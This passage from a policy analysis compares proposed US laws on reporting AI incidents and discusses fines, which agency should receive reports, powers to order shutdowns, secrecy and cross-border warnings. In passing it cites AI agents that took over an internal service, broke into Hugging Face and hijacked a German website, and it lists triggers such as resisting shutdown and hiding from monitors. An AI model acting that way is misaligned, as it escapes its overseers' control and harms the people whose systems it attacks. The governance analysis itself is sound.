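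| Trigger | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | Theft of weights, loss of control, some deception, catastrophic harm | Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitors, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million |
| Incidents during testing | Mostly covered | Covered, except deception that a test set out to elicit | Not covered |
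| Emergency orders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for not reporting | $2 million a day | $1 million a day | $2 million a day |

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these rules. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. Under FRONTIER, a report would probably have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack began. Under Moran's bill, it would have been due by 12 July, during the attack, unless Commerce had required faster reports of imminent danger. The Kill Switch Act would have required no report, because it excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in.

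FRONTIER borrows most of its wording from the state laws but drops the requirement that theft of weights or loss of control injure somebody. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so one developer might report every agent that ignored an instruction while another reported almost none. The bill also adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the definition of catastrophic risk, which would cover some human-directed hacking. An attack would still have to be enormous to qualify, so the bill wouldn't cover the $20 million attack on a water utility in the earlier example.

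Moran's bill has the best rule on near misses. A developer must report a serious event that was likely to happen and was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's safeguards. This could cover the earlier example, in which a hospital's new password kept an agent out, but not a case in which the developer's filter stopped the agent. Excluding cases of the second kind should greatly reduce the number of trivial reports. The bill also covers capabilities, so a developer might have to report that a model can build dangerous cyberattacks before anyone has used it to build one.

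The fines add up quickly because each day a company fails to report is a separate violation. A company that hid an incident for six months could owe about $180 million under FRONTIER and twice that under Moran's bill. Both totals exceed the $167 million fine that would make disclosure the cheaper choice in the earlier example, though an official or a court could impose less.

#### Where the bills stand

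Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). FRONTIER went to the same committee and several others in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. In late November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted to pass it before the session ended. One of that committee's panels scheduled a 10 December hearing on readiness for a major AI incident, according to the committee's *Not If, But When*.

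Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress convenes, will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, and Lieu will be one of their leaders in the House. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and encourages "self-policing". An accord he signed with AI executives in September is voluntary.

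Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted. A reporting law therefore probably needs either the president's consent or much wider Republican support than Moran's bill has attracted so far.

#### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

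Congress has fought over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, for longer than it has debated incident reports. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt in a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

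FRONTIER would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers over incident reporting. It is unclear whether existing state duties would survive, because the bar on enforcement suggests they would end, but the word "new" might allow them to continue. Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalize" the state frontier laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them.

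FRONTIER's pre-emption clause has no delayed start, but the under secretary would have 180 days to create the channel for federal reports. If the clause does end the state duties, developers might not have to report incidents to anyone for up to six months. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state duties until the federal channel opens.

On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would override only weaker state laws. Lieu also rejects federal rules that would stop states from setting stricter ones. For incident reporting, the most practical compromise is for developers to file one federal form per incident, with copies going to states that want them. States could still require reports of more kinds of incident. Developers would dislike the extra requirements, but they would not have to describe the same emergency to several offices while trying to contain it.

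### Which body should receive the reports?

| | Expertise | Access to intelligence | Independence | Developers' trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce | Strong on AI models | Moderate | Doubtful, because it also promotes US industry | Mixed |
| Homeland Security | Strong on infrastructure and cyberattacks | Good | Moderate | Mixed |
| Intelligence agency | Strong on foreign attackers | Best | Hard for the public to judge | Probably low |
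| Separate investigator | Congress would have to build it | Depends on its staff's clearances | Potentially the best | Good, if it cannot punish |

Commerce has the strongest case on expertise because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under agreements with the companies. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

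The Commerce Department's independence is less certain. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a large Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department then took over the case. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the sequence of events does not prove that Nvidia influenced the department. But a department that both promotes an industry and investigates it will often face suspicions of industry influence.

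Developers may be wary of the Commerce Department and tell it no more than the law requires, because it can restrict access to their models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June the department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models.

Homeland Security includes CISA, which already works with power companies, hospitals and other likely victims of a cyberattack. CISA knows less about how models fail or how they might help with a biological weapon. It also has political opponents, and ArcaMax reports that objections to the agency helped delay a long-term renewal of the law that lets companies share cyber threat information without antitrust liability.

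An intelligence agency could best connect a suspicious account to a foreign government. But if reports went there first, customers might reasonably fear that spies were reading their conversations, and foreign customers might choose another provider. It would be better for another office to collect the reports and share selected ones with the agency.

A separate investigator, similar to the aviation safety board, would avoid a conflict of interest that FRONTIER would create. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the same under secretary would write the rules, receive the reports, and license the private verifiers who check developers. If a company had a disaster soon after a licensed verifier approved its safeguards, the under secretary would have a reason to play down the failure.

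On balance, Commerce is the most practical recipient, but only if it passes reports on quickly and leaves major investigations to others. Moran's bill would allow Commerce to share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. FRONTIER's reporting section has no such provision and limits access to staff who need to know. Congress should require that reports be copied immediately to CISA and to a small team with security clearances, so that nobody has to guess which ones another agency needs.

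### Six powers, from the mildest to the strongest

#### Receiving reports

The office must have someone on duty who can tell an emergency from a routine notice. FRONTIER would require the under secretary to review every developer's report but would make reviewing reports from the public optional. That is a mistake, because the public includes victims, who sometimes notice an attack first.

A spy who stole the collected reports would learn about weaknesses in many American models at once. The first notice should therefore contain only basic facts, and the office should store working attack methods on computers with no outside connection.

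#### Sharing warnings

A warning lets other developers look for the same problem before it causes harm. A confidential alert in May might have prompted Anthropic to search its test logs two months earlier than it did. None of the three bills requires the recipient to warn other developers.

Officials could abuse this power by warning favoured companies first or by revealing a competitor's secrets. To prevent that, the office could send every affected developer the same alert at the same time, leave out the reporting company's name, and keep a log of who received what.

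#### Demanding records

A report gives only the developer's account, so officials sometimes need to see the evidence. Moran's bill would allow subpoenas, but only to check whether a company has complied with the reporting law. It would therefore be easier for Commerce to find out whether a report was late than why a safeguard failed.

The main risk is to customers' privacy. An official looking into one attack might demand every conversation about power grids, or use the incident as a pretext to read a journalist's messages. The law should tie each demand to a specific incident, limit it to certain accounts and dates, and require a judge's approval before officials read an identifiable customer's conversations. In an emergency, the judge could review the demand afterwards.

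#### Investigating independently

An investigator with legal powers could have examined OpenAI's handling of the break-in at Hugging Face, which the outside researchers had to leave out.

FRONTIER would allow the under secretary to require a new assessment after an incident, but a verifier hired by the developer would carry it out. The rule would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Lau and colleagues report that a new House caucus also wants to assess the causes of AI incidents, but a caucus cannot compel anyone to give evidence.

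Investigators would see the company's valuable secrets, and some might later want jobs with its rivals. They might also protect the government, for example if officials had ignored an earlier report. A separate body should appoint them, bar them from working for a competitor for a fixed period, and publish its findings about the government as well as the company.

#### Ordering changes

Ortega would make the agency's recommendations binding on every relevant developer, and Trahan's revision would let officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

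Moran's bill takes nearly the opposite approach. To encourage honest reports, it bars every level of government from using them to regulate or take enforcement action against the developer that filed them. Officials may still use a report to respond to or prevent a danger, but it is unclear whether this exception covers a permanent new safety rule. A company could therefore argue that the government may learn from its report but not make it fix the problem. A better rule would ban punishment based on the report but expressly allow orders to repair the fault.

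A bad order could make every developer adopt the same weak defence. An administration might also order a change in the name of safety to keep models from criticising it. Orders should specify the result and leave the method to the developer. They should also relate to a listed threat, expire unless officials renew them, and be open to appeal.

#### Ordering a shutdown

When a model is helping an ongoing attack, stopping the model may save lives. FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one the developer uses only internally. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security act after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only once it determined that a covered incident had occurred.

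Neither power would work on open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A shutdown could also do serious harm if hospitals or utilities depended on the model. The power to shut down a company's main product is also the easiest to abuse, because the threat alone may make the company obey an unrelated demand.

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long an order lasts | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days at a time | No fixed limit |
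| First appeal | Hearing on request, with a decision within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within 5 days |
| Access to a court | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Directly to a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Under FRONTIER, a company could lose access to its market for weeks before a court considered whether the danger was real. For a model that earns $10 billion a year, 45 days off the market would cost about $1.2 billion. The Kill Switch Act would get the case to court faster, but an order under it could last indefinitely. A good law would require early court review and make orders expire automatically.

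Both bills let officials take steps short of a full shutdown, such as suspending certain accounts or disabling a capability. FRONTIER would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage improvised vetoes like those of June 2026, although an administration could still give a different reason for restricting a model.

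### How much should stay secret?

A detailed report can help attackers until developers have fixed the weakness. But if reports are kept completely secret, other companies repeat the mistake, and nobody outside government can tell whether officials ignored a warning.

FRONTIER would let every state attorney general opt in to receive the federal reports. This would help states enforce the law, but it would also create more places where a report could leak. If 50 offices each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40%. To limit that risk, states could receive the basic facts immediately and the technical details only when they needed them for a case.

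An anonymised annual summary reveals little to attackers, but the public may not learn much from it either. If it mentions only one theft of model weights, industry insiders may guess whose weights were stolen, while other readers learn nothing about the cause. The summary also omits anything the law does not cover, so California's first one could leave out the break-in at Hugging Face.

A classified annex can include names, attack methods and intelligence about the attacker. FRONTIER would allow such an annex when the Commerce Secretary tells congressional committees about an emergency order. Moran's bill would instead require Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of every report, within 48 hours if serious harm was imminent or continuing and within 30 days otherwise. It does not require a public summary, so independent researchers could not check whether the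 system worked, although members of Congress could question officials in private.

A law should require both the annex and the public summary. The annex would let people with clearances judge whether officials handled a particular case well. The public summary could give figures that wouldn't help anyone plan an attack, such as the typical delay between an incident and its discovery, the number of warnings the office sent, and the number of weaknesses that remained unfixed after 90 days. Once developers had fixed a weakness, the office could publish a fuller account unless an official explained in writing to Congress why the details should stay secret.

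### Incidents that cross borders

An agent running in one country can break into computers in another within seconds, as OpenAI's agents did when they hijacked a German website in May. The EU's AI Office is an obvious partner for the United States because developers such as OpenAI already have to report serious incidents to it.

The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality agreement with the EU. The United States has no federal office that receives compulsory AI incident reports, so the EU's AI Office has no natural counterpart there. If Congress creates one, the two offices could agree on a short common form and on who may see the completed forms. Their laws would not need to be identical, because each office could forward reports of the incidents its own law covered.

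Exchanges with China would have the narrower purpose of preventing a runaway agent from starting a conflict. If an American company's agent disabled a Chinese power station during a test, China might believe that the US military had ordered the attack. Neither government is likely to tell the other about weaknesses in its best models, but both have an interest in preventing such a conflict. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced an AI-incident channel after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

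In a quick message, the United States could tell the Chinese authorities when the incident began, which network addresses the agent was using, and whether the developer had stopped it. They could block those addresses and see for themselves whether the attack ended. They could not be sure that the attack was an accident, because a government could blame a runaway agent for a deliberate operation. The message would be more believable if the United States had reported smaller accidents through the same channel before.
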